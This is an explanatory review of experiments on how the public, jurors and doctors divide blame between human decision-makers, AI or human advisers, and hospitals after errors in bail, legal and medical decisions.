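Some legal scholars worry that algorithms will let officials avoid blame, because a judge who follows a risk score can point to it if the decision goes wrong, while a judge who overrides it has to explain why. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public would blame officials less when they use algorithms. In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides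 alone. In others, the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

In two representative US samples from 2021, with 2,765 participants in total, people blamed the algorithm if it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. On a scale converted to 0–100, the judge received about 9 points more blame for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for rejecting its advice. Neither increase was statistically reliable in a third sample of 1,423 people in March 2022, so the safest conclusion is that the advice made little difference to how much people blamed the judge. The source of the advice, whether the algorithm, the probation officer or both, also made no reliable difference.

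Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement blamed the judge more. In their comments, participants often said that deciding was the judge's job. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than those with the least trust did.

Judges may expect more protection than the public would give them. In Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, cited by Ozer and colleagues, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they turn out to be wrong.

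In Avery's bail experiment, a judge who relied on an AI received more of the fault than one who relied on a human expert. This need not conflict with the other results, because participants divided the fault between the judge and the expert, so blaming the AI less than the human expert would have been enough to raise the judge's share. Leib's responsibility scale also divides a fixed total, which could explain why the punishments did not differ.

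### When the adviser does more of the work

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people held the human less responsible as the AI's role grew. They showed 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a legal case that went wrong because the process had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer and the AI on 1-to-7 scales that combined blame, legal responsibility and related judgements.

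| What the AI did | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The AI received more responsibility than the human only in the third version, where the reviewer was hardly making the decision. As in Longin's study, the AI's responsibility rose by more than the human's fell.

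The versions differed in what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the study can't show which of these mattered. In Ozer's experiment, the judge had full authority with or without advice, and participants did not blame the judge less for having an adviser. Losing authority may therefore reduce a person's blame more than receiving advice does.

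But Longin's driver also had full control of the car and was still judged less responsible when the assistant was active. Perhaps this is because the driver needed the assistant to notice the other car in poor visibility, whereas a judge can study the case without an algorithm. If so, people excuse a decision-maker who depends on the adviser for facts more than one who only receives a second opinion. None of the three studies tested this directly.

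### Could the user have caught the mistake?

An AI adviser can explain its recommendation, which might help a user notice when it is wrong. Mara and colleagues tested whether explanations change who gets the blame. In their first experiment, 410 people looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which to pick, with help from an AI app. About half saw only the app's classification. The others also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the classification most, along with similar example images. Participants then read a story in which following the app's advice poisoned a friend.

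People who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less than those who had not (3.7 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they did not reliably blame themselves more (5.5 against 5.3). The researchers thought that people without explanations might find it easier to use the app as a scapegoat, because they had less chance of spotting its mistakes. If so, people who saw explanations should also have blamed themselves more, so the self-blame result does not clearly support this idea.

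The effect on the AI's blame did not replicate either. In the second experiment, the three groups that saw different kinds of explanations gave the AI average blame ratings of 4.5 to 4.6, compared with 4.7 in a group without explanations, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. The group that saw example images blamed themselves 0.3 points more, but given the number of comparisons, that could also be due to chance. Any effect of explanations on blame is probably small. The experiments may also have missed part of it, because the explanations accompanied the earlier photographs and not the poisonous mushroom in the story. A user might receive more blame for ignoring visible signs of that particular mistake.

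Obligation and capacity seem to affect blame more than explanations do, as the path model of blame predicts. Most people's written reasons for blaming someone concerned what that party should or could have done, although self-blame correlated only weakly (0.17) with believing that one could have recognised the mistake. One participant said that an expert could have checked the mushroom, and others said that the developers should have checked their app or that the friend should have looked before eating. These answers describe how people justify blame, which may not be what caused it.

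Small changes to the story may have had a larger effect than the explanations did. In the first experiment, participants blamed themselves clearly more than the AI. In the second, they blamed themselves and the AI almost equally (4.7 and 4.6), followed by the developers (4.3) and the friend (3.7). The second story stated outright that the AI had classified the mushroom as edible, which draws attention to the AI's mistake. It also described the friend as a mushroom enthusiast, which gives the participant a reason to expect that the friend would notice the mistake.

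### How large is the adviser's share?

These studies used different scales, so the ratings here are converted to a scale of 0 to 100 for rough comparison. The last column shows the AI's rating as a percentage of the AI's and the decision-maker's ratings combined.

| Study | AI adviser | Decision-maker | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | Warning system, after a crash | 60–77 | 26–43 | 30–36% |
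| Leib and colleagues | Selfish advice, followed | 64 | 36 | 36% |
| Avery | Bail recommendation | 62 | 38 | 38% |
| Liu and Li | Legal recommendation | 57 | 37 | 39% |
| Mara and colleagues, first experiment | Mushroom app | 74 | 49 | 40% |
| Mara and colleagues, second experiment | Mushroom app | 62 | 61 | 49% |

The shares fall between about a third and a half, a narrow range for such different stories. They are approximate because some participants rated blame while others rated fault or responsibility, and participants in the mushroom study judged themselves. Leib's and Avery's participants also had to divide a fixed total, while the others rated each party separately. Hanson's advisers, whom people blamed as if they had made the decision, might have received a larger share than any of these.

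Longin's participants held a warning system with AI more responsible than one without it, but an AI adviser seems to receive slightly less responsibility than a human adviser. The difference between AI and human advisers was 2 points out of 100 in Leib's study and 9 in Avery's, both on scales that divided responsibility between the adviser and the decision-maker. People may therefore see an AI adviser as something between a tool and a person. That ordering comes from separate experiments, because Longin and colleagues did not include a human adviser, such as a passenger who calls out a warning, and neither Leib nor Avery included an ordinary tool.

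## In medicine, are AI advisers blamed more than human advisers?

In the most direct medical test, participants held an AI adviser much less responsible than a human colleague. Other medical experiments found no difference, or found that people disapproved more of an AI's choice, but they tested different roles or asked different questions. Outside medicine, AI advisers also seem to receive slightly less responsibility than human ones, though some findings give reason to expect the opposite in medicine. People who read about a crash usually blame a machine driver more than a human one, and they might be just as hard on a machine that misreads a scan. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, participants also blamed a robot more than a human for giving the same advice about a runaway train in a mine.

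### Wrong advice about a tumour

In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) told people in Germany about Maria, a patient being screened for cancer. A physician examines an image of her breast with advice from either a colleague or "an artificial intelligence". The researchers varied who gave the advice, whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the advice was right and whether the physician followed it, creating 16 versions. In one, the adviser finds no tumour although Maria has one, the physician follows the advice, and Maria goes without the treatment she needs.

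The researchers aimed to survey a representative sample. They analysed only the 1,653 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly, excluding 723 others, so the final sample may represent the public less well. Participants rated the physician's moral responsibility for the wrong treatment from 0 to 6. On a separate screen, they gave independent ratings to the adviser, the hospital's management, the physician's instructors, the patient, and either the colleague's instructors or the AI's developers.

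The table shows three of the averages for cases in which the physician followed wrong advice.

| Party | Advice from a colleague | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 4.66 | 2.72 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.97 | 3.56 |
| Hospital management | 2.37 | 3.19 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, the colleague's rating would be 78 and the AI's 45. That gap is far larger than Leib and colleagues or Avery found, but participants in those studies divided their ratings between the parties. Here, the colleague's rating is 48% of the combined total for the colleague and the physician. The AI's share would be about 34% if the physician's rating in that case was close to the average for all the AI versions. That difference of 14 points is only a little larger than the 9 points Avery found.

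The developers and the hospital were rated more responsible when the adviser was an AI, which roughly offset the AI's lower rating. After a wrong diagnosis, the ratings of all six parties added up to 15.8 with a colleague and 15.6 with an AI. The method didn't require these totals to match, so their closeness could be a coincidence. Without the AI's own rating, the second total is 13.7. Krügel and colleagues point out that many ethicists think a machine can't bear moral responsibility. On that view, people assign some of the responsibility to something that can't bear it, and the humans involved carry less than they would in an all-human team.

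Participants' ratings of the physician and the adviser did not differ reliably between missed tumours and false alarms. Participants who thought machines might one day become conscious held the AI more responsible, but this belief was unrelated to their ratings of the human colleague.

### What happened to the physician's responsibility

The physician was rated the most responsible party whether the adviser was an AI or a colleague. Across all 16 versions, the physician's average responsibility rating was 5.22 with an AI adviser and 5.02 with a colleague, a reliable difference equivalent to about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Half of those versions ended in a correct diagnosis, so the ratings mix credit with blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a larger difference in the same direction when an employee worked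 on bank loans with an AI instead of another person.

Physicians were blamed almost as much for following wrong advice as for overruling correct advice. A physician who wrongly overruled a colleague received a blame rating of 5.23, compared with 4.97 for one who followed a colleague's mistake, and the difference was barely reliable. When the adviser was an AI, blame did not clearly differ between the two errors.

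A small study from Thailand also suggests that people blame a decision-maker more for rejecting a human's advice than for rejecting an AI's. มกรธวัช, เพียรดี and colleagues (2026) gave 97 psychology students at Thammasat University nine medical scenarios each, in which the decision-maker rejected advice and the outcome was bad. The students blamed the decision-maker most when the adviser was human, less when it was an AI with a humanlike mind, and least when it was an ordinary AI, though the difference between the two AIs fell just short of statistical significance. Whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI made no reliable difference. Because every student read all nine scenarios, they could easily see what the study was about and may have adjusted their answers to fit.

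Ozer and colleagues found no such pattern when a judge rejected advice from an algorithm or a probation officer. Perhaps people expect a doctor to defer to another doctor's expertise more than they expect a judge to defer to a probation officer.

### An AI therapist and the people behind it

Results from mental health care look different at first. In an experiment by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, a clinician recommends a support service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. For some of the 298 participants, the service is a chatbot from a company whose founder is also its chief AI officer. For the others, it is a telephone helpline with a human therapist, and the founder is also the lead trainer. The therapist, human or AI, either calms the patient and guides her through breathing exercises, follows a script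 without responding to what she says, or behaves uncaringly.

Participants rated Alex, the therapist and Carol separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the outcome and how blameworthy each was. Ratings of BeBetter and Ben did not differ reliably on either question, at any level of empathy. But when the three parties were taken together, participants rated them higher on both questions in the AI version than in the human version.

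Both results can be true because participants blamed Ben much more than Alex or Carol when he was uncaring, but blamed BeBetter, Alex and Carol about equally when BeBetter was uncaring. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants in the human version give Ben 60 points, Alex 25 and Carol 20, an average of 35. In the AI version, they give BeBetter 55, Alex 50 and Carol 45, an average of 50. The therapist receives only 5 points less, but the average rises by 15 because Alex and Carol receive more.

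The story gave participants some reason to treat Alex and Carol differently. A chatbot's designer has closer control over what it tells a patient than a trainer has over what a helpline worker says. Recommending a chatbot to a distressed patient may also seem riskier than recommending a helpline. One participant thought the founder should have "trained the software better before playing with people's lives", and another wanted Carol to have done more research on BeBetter. The extra blame may therefore be for putting an AI in that position, as it seems to have been for the owners and passengers of driverless cars in Zhai and colleagues' experiments.

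Carro and Lagnado cite the study as evidence that people judge humans and AI similarly in healthcare. That fits the results for the two therapists but leaves out the higher blame on everyone else. Even for the therapists, the evidence of similarity is weak. Only about 50 people read each version, and the researchers compared so many pairs of averages that they had to apply a strict statistical correction. If the ratings varied about as much as in Carro and Lagnado's own experiments, BeBetter's and Ben's average ratings would have had to differ by roughly 20 points for the difference to be statistically reliable. The study would probably have detected a gap as large as the one between Krügel's two advisers, but it could easily have missed a gap of 10 points in either direction.

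When the therapist was scripted or uncaring, participants thought that Ben, the human, could foresee what would happen better than BeBetter, the chatbot, but they did not reliably blame him more. Qiao and colleagues suggest a possible bias against AI, since people held the chatbot just as accountable while believing that it was less able to foresee the outcome. But participants may have blamed Ben somewhat more, and the study may have been too small to detect it. Participants also thought that BeBetter's developer could foresee the outcome better than BeBetter could, which may be why they blamed the developer as much as the chatbot.

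Blame depended more on how empathetic the therapist was than on whether the therapist was an AI or a human. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the level of empathy explains about a third of the variation in average blame, and the difference between the AI and human versions about 5%. Participants' comments suggest some disagreement. One wrote that BeBetter was a computer program and could not be blamed, while another said that the assistant should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language.

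In both the tumour and therapist studies, participants assigned more responsibility to the people behind the machine than to the people behind its human counterpart. Stojilović and colleagues found the same for the companies and programmers behind a self-driving taxi. The tumour and therapist studies differ only on the machine itself. Participants in the tumour study held it much less responsible than the human, so the total responsibility they assigned hardly changed, whereas those in the therapist study held it about as responsible, and the total rose.

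### Who will answer for the advice?

People also judge how responsible an adviser is before anything has gone wrong. Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, asked 806 people to rate a human and an algorithmic adviser and then choose one. Participants imagined sitting on a clinical trials committee in the medical version and on a board making an investment in the financial version. They saw the human adviser as more responsible. This made them more likely to choose the human, even after the researchers accounted for how competent each adviser seemed.

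The researchers tested the explanation that people want someone to share the burden if a decision turns out badly. Some participants read a disclaimer that the adviser would bear no responsibility. It lowered the human adviser's perceived responsibility but not the algorithm's, perhaps because participants had never expected an algorithm to answer for its advice. Participants rated responsibility immediately before making their choice, which may have prompted them to think about it when they otherwise would not have.

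This general responsibility is different from blame for a particular error. A doctor might prefer a colleague's opinion because a colleague can be held responsible, and still blame an algorithm more for a mistake that a colleague would have caught. Gazit and colleagues did not tell participants about any mistake, so their result can't show how much participants would have blamed either adviser for one.

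The tumour study can roughly separate the two. When the physician ignored correct advice and made a wrong diagnosis, the colleague still received a rating of 2.02 and the AI 0.87. When the physician followed wrong advice, the ratings were 4.66 and 2.72. Being wrong therefore raised the colleague's rating by 2.6 points and the AI's by 1.9. More than half of the gap between the advisers was already there when their advice was correct, which suggests that people see the colleague as a fuller participant in the diagnosis whether or not the advice is right. The rest of the gap arose because the AI's rating rose less when it was wrong. This comparison is only approximate, because the physician also behaved differently in the two cases.

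If doctors think as Gazit's participants did, they may turn to a colleague even when an algorithm would give more accurate advice. If they do so to share responsibility, it may not help much, because the physician in Krügel's study was held almost as responsible after following a colleague's advice as after following an AI's.

### Disapproval of end-of-life decisions

The clearest sign that people judge medical AI more harshly than human doctors comes from decisions that are not mistakes. In eight experiments on end-of-life care, published in 2025 with 5,837 participants in total, people approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made or merely recommended the decision than when a human doctor did. But disapproval is not the same as blame, so these results do not show that people blame AI advisers more than human ones.

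The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, and also in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. So people did not object to every medical decision by an AI, or even to every decision that ends a life. They may have objected less to an AI that carries out a patient's wishes than to one that weighs whether the patient should go on living. Two further experiments traced part of the disapproval to doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain its decisions.

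The researchers found the difference both when the AI recommended and when it decided. They list the level of automation among the factors that influence the difference, so it may have been smaller in one role than in the other.

Someone can also disapprove of an AI's decision without blaming the AI for an error. They may think a hospital should never let an AI recommend withdrawing life support, and therefore blame the hospital rather than the AI if the recommendation is wrong. Participants in these experiments judged whether a choice was acceptable, and the choice could have been medically sound. Krügel's participants, by contrast, knew the advice was wrong and judged who was responsible for the result.

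### Why the results differ

The AI's role is one possible explanation. Krügel's AI advised a physician who made the decision, and participants held it much less responsible than a human in the same role. BeBetter dealt with the patient directly and was blamed about as much as Ben. Meier and colleagues, whose stories included medical ones, also found no general difference when humans and machines acted independently. People may therefore be less lenient towards a machine when it does more by itself.

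Some medical systems are not clearly advisers or decision-makers. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of a triage tool that wrongly classifies an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient then dies. The tool resembles Krügel's adviser if staff treat its ranking as a suggestion, but it in effect makes the decision if they simply see patients in the order it gives them.

The results also depend on whose answers the researchers count. On a scale of 0 to 10, participants in the mine experiment blamed the robot adviser more than the human one, by 4.2 to 3.3 when the adviser recommended diverting the train and by 5.3 to 3.4 when it recommended not diverting it. But the researchers had excluded the 39% of participants in the robot group who said a robot was not a proper target of blame. If the researchers had included those people and counted each of their answers as 0, the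 robot's average would have fallen to about 2.4, below the human's.

Krügel and colleagues did not exclude people who refused to blame a machine. If 39% of their participants also refused and rated the AI at 0, the others would have given it about 4.5 out of 6 on average for wrong advice that the physician followed, almost the same as the human colleague's 4.7. It is unknown whether that many refused. But it could be that people willing to blame a machine blame the AI more than a human, while the public as a whole blames it less on average.

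The experiments also differ in whether participants could blame anyone besides the adviser. In the mine experiment, participants rated only the adviser, so people who were angry with the robot's makers could express it only by blaming the robot. Krügel's participants could also give points to the developers, and after wrong advice they gave the developers more points than they gave the AI.

The severity of the harm may matter too. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants read a story about heart attack treatment and blamed an AI system more if its decision led to the patient's death. The study did not test whether a death raises blame more for an AI than for a person. Krügel's story leaves out what happened to Maria, which may have kept down the ratings of both the AI and the colleague. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found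 that human and AI advisers received similar blame in bail decisions, where the harm is of a different kind.

Krügel's study is the best guide to cases where a doctor acts on an adviser's mistake, because it is the only one of these medical experiments that compares human and AI advisers in that situation and measures responsibility for the error. It does not support the idea that people blame AI advisers more. But its evidence, collected before 2024, comes from a single story about one kind of scan in one country. The AI in the story also had no name, maker or record of past performance. Patients might expect more of a system they knew had been more accurate than the hospital's specialists, and blame it more when it was wrong.

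## How does a clinician's part in the work change blame on doctors and hospitals?

Experiments published since 2025 suggest that people's judgments of both the doctor and the hospital depend partly on whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's result, how thoroughly the doctor checks that result, and whether a doctor is involved at all. Mock jurors were hardest on a radiologist who missed something that AI had detected, but were much less harsh if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. People also held a hospital more responsible for harm when AI was involved, unless a doctor had worked closely with the AI.

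### Missing what the AI detected

In June 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on malpractice suits against radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. The researchers recruited 1,334 adults living in the US, according to 2 Minute Medicine, to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

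Some participants read about a radiologist working without AI. Others read that an AI system had detected the abnormality, or that it had missed it too, and some of them also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
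|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI detected the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI labels normal that actually contain an abnormality.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was about 18 percentage points higher when the AI gave the correct result than when the radiologist worked without AI. It was only 6 points lower when the AI also missed the problem, a difference that could easily be chance because each condition had at most about 270 participants. The AI's miss clearly helped the radiologist's legal position only when jurors also learned the AI's error rate.

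Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes. That doesn't explain the fall to 33%, because the radiologist in that case had not contradicted the AI. Jurors may have used the error rate to judge how much reason the radiologist had to suspect a bleed.

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 such patients have a bleed. The AI correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. A patient's chance of having a bleed is 10% before the AI's result, 50% (90 in 180) if the AI flags the scan, and about 1% (10 in 820) if it doesn't.

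These percentages leave out what the radiologist sees in the scan, but they show how the AI's result changes the risk that a report of no bleed is wrong. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the degree of blame for a missed bleed increases with that risk. Jurors who are harsher on a radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm are therefore not necessarily biased. If the AI flags nothing, a low false omission rate would also give the radiologist a good reason to expect a normal scan.

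By contrast, Krügel's participants did not clearly blame a physician more for overruling a correct AI than for following a mistaken one, but their ratings were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. Bernstein's jurors had to give a yes-or-no verdict and were almost evenly split when no AI was involved, so a shift in opinion was easier to detect. The jurors were also judging legal liability rather than moral responsibility.

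### Following the AI or following standard care

Doctors accused of malpractice often argue that they gave standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether following AI advice also helps a doctor's defense. In their story, an ovarian cancer patient gets worse after chemotherapy and sues her doctor. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dosage or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation.

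The researchers recruited members of the public in the US and Germany in 2023, and German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American juries decide for themselves which side's experts to believe. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. A doctor who rejected one dosage gave the other, so the averages can be grouped by what Ella received:

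| Dosage given | Dosage the AI recommended | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07.)

Americans' ratings rose by 0.42 points when the doctor followed the AI's advice, whichever dosage the doctor gave, and by 0.29 points when the dosage was standard, whichever one the AI had recommended. They therefore rated a doctor who departed from standard care on the AI's advice about as highly as one who gave standard care against it. The German public gave more weight to standard care, and the AI's support reliably affected their ratings only when the dosage was standard. The German doctors rated a nonstandard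 dosage as highly as a standard one if the AI had recommended it.

The American results match those of an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, which used the same story. That pattern and Bernstein's both suggest that a doctor who contradicts AI takes a legal risk, but the risk in Ella's case seems modest. Participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable, since every average was above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

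### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein and four colleagues again used a story about a brain bleed in a March 2026 *Nature Health* study. In the story, a 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor is considering t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, and orders a scan to rule one out. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no evidence of a bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

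Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read it without the AI, read it again after the AI had flagged it, and reached the same conclusion both times. All participants were told beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

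AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

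The 75% is close to the 2025 study's result for the same situation, and the 53% is close to that study's 56% for a radiologist without AI. Reading the scan first without the AI may therefore remove the whole penalty for contradicting it, although the comparison is between separate samples.

The extra reading may have helped the radiologist because jurors gave credit for effort, as participants did in Stojilović's taxi experiment. Jurors may also have thought that a bleed must be hard to see if a radiologist missed it twice. The researchers didn't test either explanation. Under the path model of blame, the extra reading should have increased blame, because a radiologist who looks twice has two chances to find the bleed and so a greater capacity to prevent harm.

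In the second version, unlike the first, the radiologist read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. If the number of readings affects blame, a radiologist could look again after an alarm, but if forming an opinion independently matters, the hospital would have to withhold the AI's result until the radiologist had reached a conclusion. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing a version in which the radiologist looks twice after the alarm. It is also unknown whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality.

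Whatever the reason, a second reading that also misses the bleed does not help the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries more about radiologists who suspect that the AI is wrong but go along with it because overruling it is legally risky. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests, and everyone pays more for health care. In the stroke case, going along with a false alarm could do greater harm, since a patient who needed t-PA might not get it. It also might not protect the radiologist, because Krügel's participants held physicians about as responsible for false alarms as for missed tumours.

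### When people blame the hospital

In the juror experiments, only the radiologist was on trial. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked about the hospital instead. Participants read about an injury caused by medical care and rated how responsible the hospital was, and how likely they would be to complain to it and to take legal action against it.

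The first experiment, with 299 people, nearly all in the UK, attributed the injury to an AI, a doctor or both. The second, with 602 people, mostly in the UK and US, divided the work between doctor and AI in three ways, which Cambridge Judge Business School describes. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has only a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces a result and the doctor then reviews or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and actively works the AI's input into it.

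The ratings below appear to be on seven-point scales. Those from the first experiment are adjusted for participants' country.

| Experiment | Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI only | 5.80 | 5.88 | 5.46 |
| 1 | Doctor and AI | 5.10 | 5.11 | 4.82 |
| 1 | Doctor only | 4.67 | 4.57 | 4.23 |
| 2 | AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| 2 | Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
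| 2 | Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| 2 | Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| 2 | Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Adding a doctor who only oversaw the AI did not help the hospital. Even a doctor who reviewed the AI's result made no reliable difference to any of the three ratings. Only interactive collaboration clearly helped. It lowered the hospital's responsibility almost to the level for a doctor working alone, and it also reduced complaints. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the half-point difference in responsibility between interactive and sequential collaboration is too large to be due to chance.

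The evidence on lawsuits is weaker. Interactive collaboration was rated 4.09 for legal action, between AI alone and a doctor alone, and not reliably different from either. People who held the hospital more responsible were more inclined to sue, but the correlation was only 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second. Participants also only said whether they would probably sue, which is much easier than suing.

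Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, thinks people react badly because they doubt that an AI can diagnose their particular condition. People may also see using AI as the hospital's decision but blame a doctor's mistake on the doctor. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* reports a survey result that would fit this explanation, with 110 of 146 respondents agreeing that a hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results from AI used without human supervision. In Choi's experiments, all three ratings concerned the hospital, so the lower ratings when a doctor worked alone could mean that participants blamed the doctor instead, rather than being more forgiving overall.

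### When the AI corrects the expert

An AI can also catch an expert's mistake before it does harm. Two studies from 2026 tested how this affects trust, but they did not measure blame. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student choosing courses with a human academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser initially missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then discovered the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically.

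Although every student ended up with a valid schedule, participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, considered the adviser less expert and were less willing to use the adviser again. Their trust in the AI did not differ reliably between versions where it caught a mistake and versions where there was no mistake to catch.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then adapted the design to medicine. They asked 166 people to imagine being a patient while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. In half the versions, the technician made two mistakes, either losing sight of the vein or producing a poor image. The technician corrected them with help from a reference book, an AI the technician had to consult, or an AI that monitored the scan automatically. The final scan was always satisfactory.

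When the researchers combined the two sets of data, mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, while trust in the AI again showed no reliable change. The combined data include the same 157 people as the first study, so this result does not independently confirm it.

How the AI was used affected participants' judgments of the technician, but not of the academic adviser. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 with automatic monitoring, 5.0 when the technician consulted the AI and 4.6 when the technician used a book. These averages cover scans with and without mistakes. Perhaps the technician seemed unsure when stopping to look something up, which automatic monitoring didn't require. If so, an expert who chooses to check may look worse than one whose work a machine checks automatically.

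In both studies the mistake mainly reduced trust in the expert, but the AI never made an error, so participants had little reason to change their opinion of it. In the combined analysis, the researchers found a reliable effect on trust in the expert and none on trust in the AI. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two effects differed, which they didn't run. In the course-planning paper, Kim and colleagues suggest that responsibility stays with the human, but acknowledge that they inferred this from the trust ratings. A patient can trust a technician less without thinking that the technician deserves criticism.

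### One missed bleed under different arrangements

We can use the brain bleed case to see who would gain and lose from each arrangement. The table combines the two juror experiments with Choi's second experiment. In Choi's stories, the injury was due at least partly to the AI, except when a doctor worked alone, so we can't use them to judge cases in which the AI was right.

| What happened | Jurors against the radiologist | Hospital's responsibility |
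|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked alone and missed the bleed | 56% | 4.8 |
| The AI missed the bleed, and so did a radiologist who reviewed its result | 50% | 5.4 |
| The AI missed the bleed, and so did a radiologist who combined its result with an independent assessment | Not measured | 4.9 |
| The AI detected the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once and overruled it | 75% | Not measured |
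| The AI detected the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the alarm and overruled it | 53% | Not measured |
| The AI worked alone and missed the bleed | No radiologist to judge | 5.6 |

For the same injury to the patient, a radiologist is blamed no more, and possibly less, when an AI makes the same mistake than when no AI is used, especially if jurors learn the AI's false omission rate. People hold the hospital more responsible than if the radiologist had worked alone, though an independent assessment would largely remove that increase. When the AI is right, the radiologist is blamed much more after a single reading but hardly any more after two.

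The patient gains only if the radiologist accepts the correct alarm. The radiologist then avoids a lawsuit, but Kim's results suggest that a patient who learned of the correction might trust the radiologist less.

### Does involving the doctor protect the hospital?

In Choi's experiment, participants held the hospital no less responsible when a doctor had a limited oversight role than when the AI worked alone. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would suggest that a hospital might add a doctor mainly to have someone else to blame, and adding one does give patients a person to sue. But if people also blame a doctor in this limited role for failing to catch the AI's mistake, the arrangement exposes the doctor without helping the hospital. Participants were not asked about the doctor, so this remains a guess.

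Once a doctor is involved, deeper involvement may help both the doctor and the hospital. In the arrangements that were best for Choi's hospital and Bernstein's radiologist, the doctor formed an opinion independently of the AI. Liu and Li's result seems to contradict this, because people held a legal reviewer more responsible the more of the work the reviewer did. But that reviewer also gained more authority over the decision, while Bernstein's two radiologists both had full authority and one took more care. People may hold someone more responsible for having more authority and blame them less for taking more care. If so, the effect on a doctor would depend on whether the hospital increased the doctor's authority or the care the doctor took.

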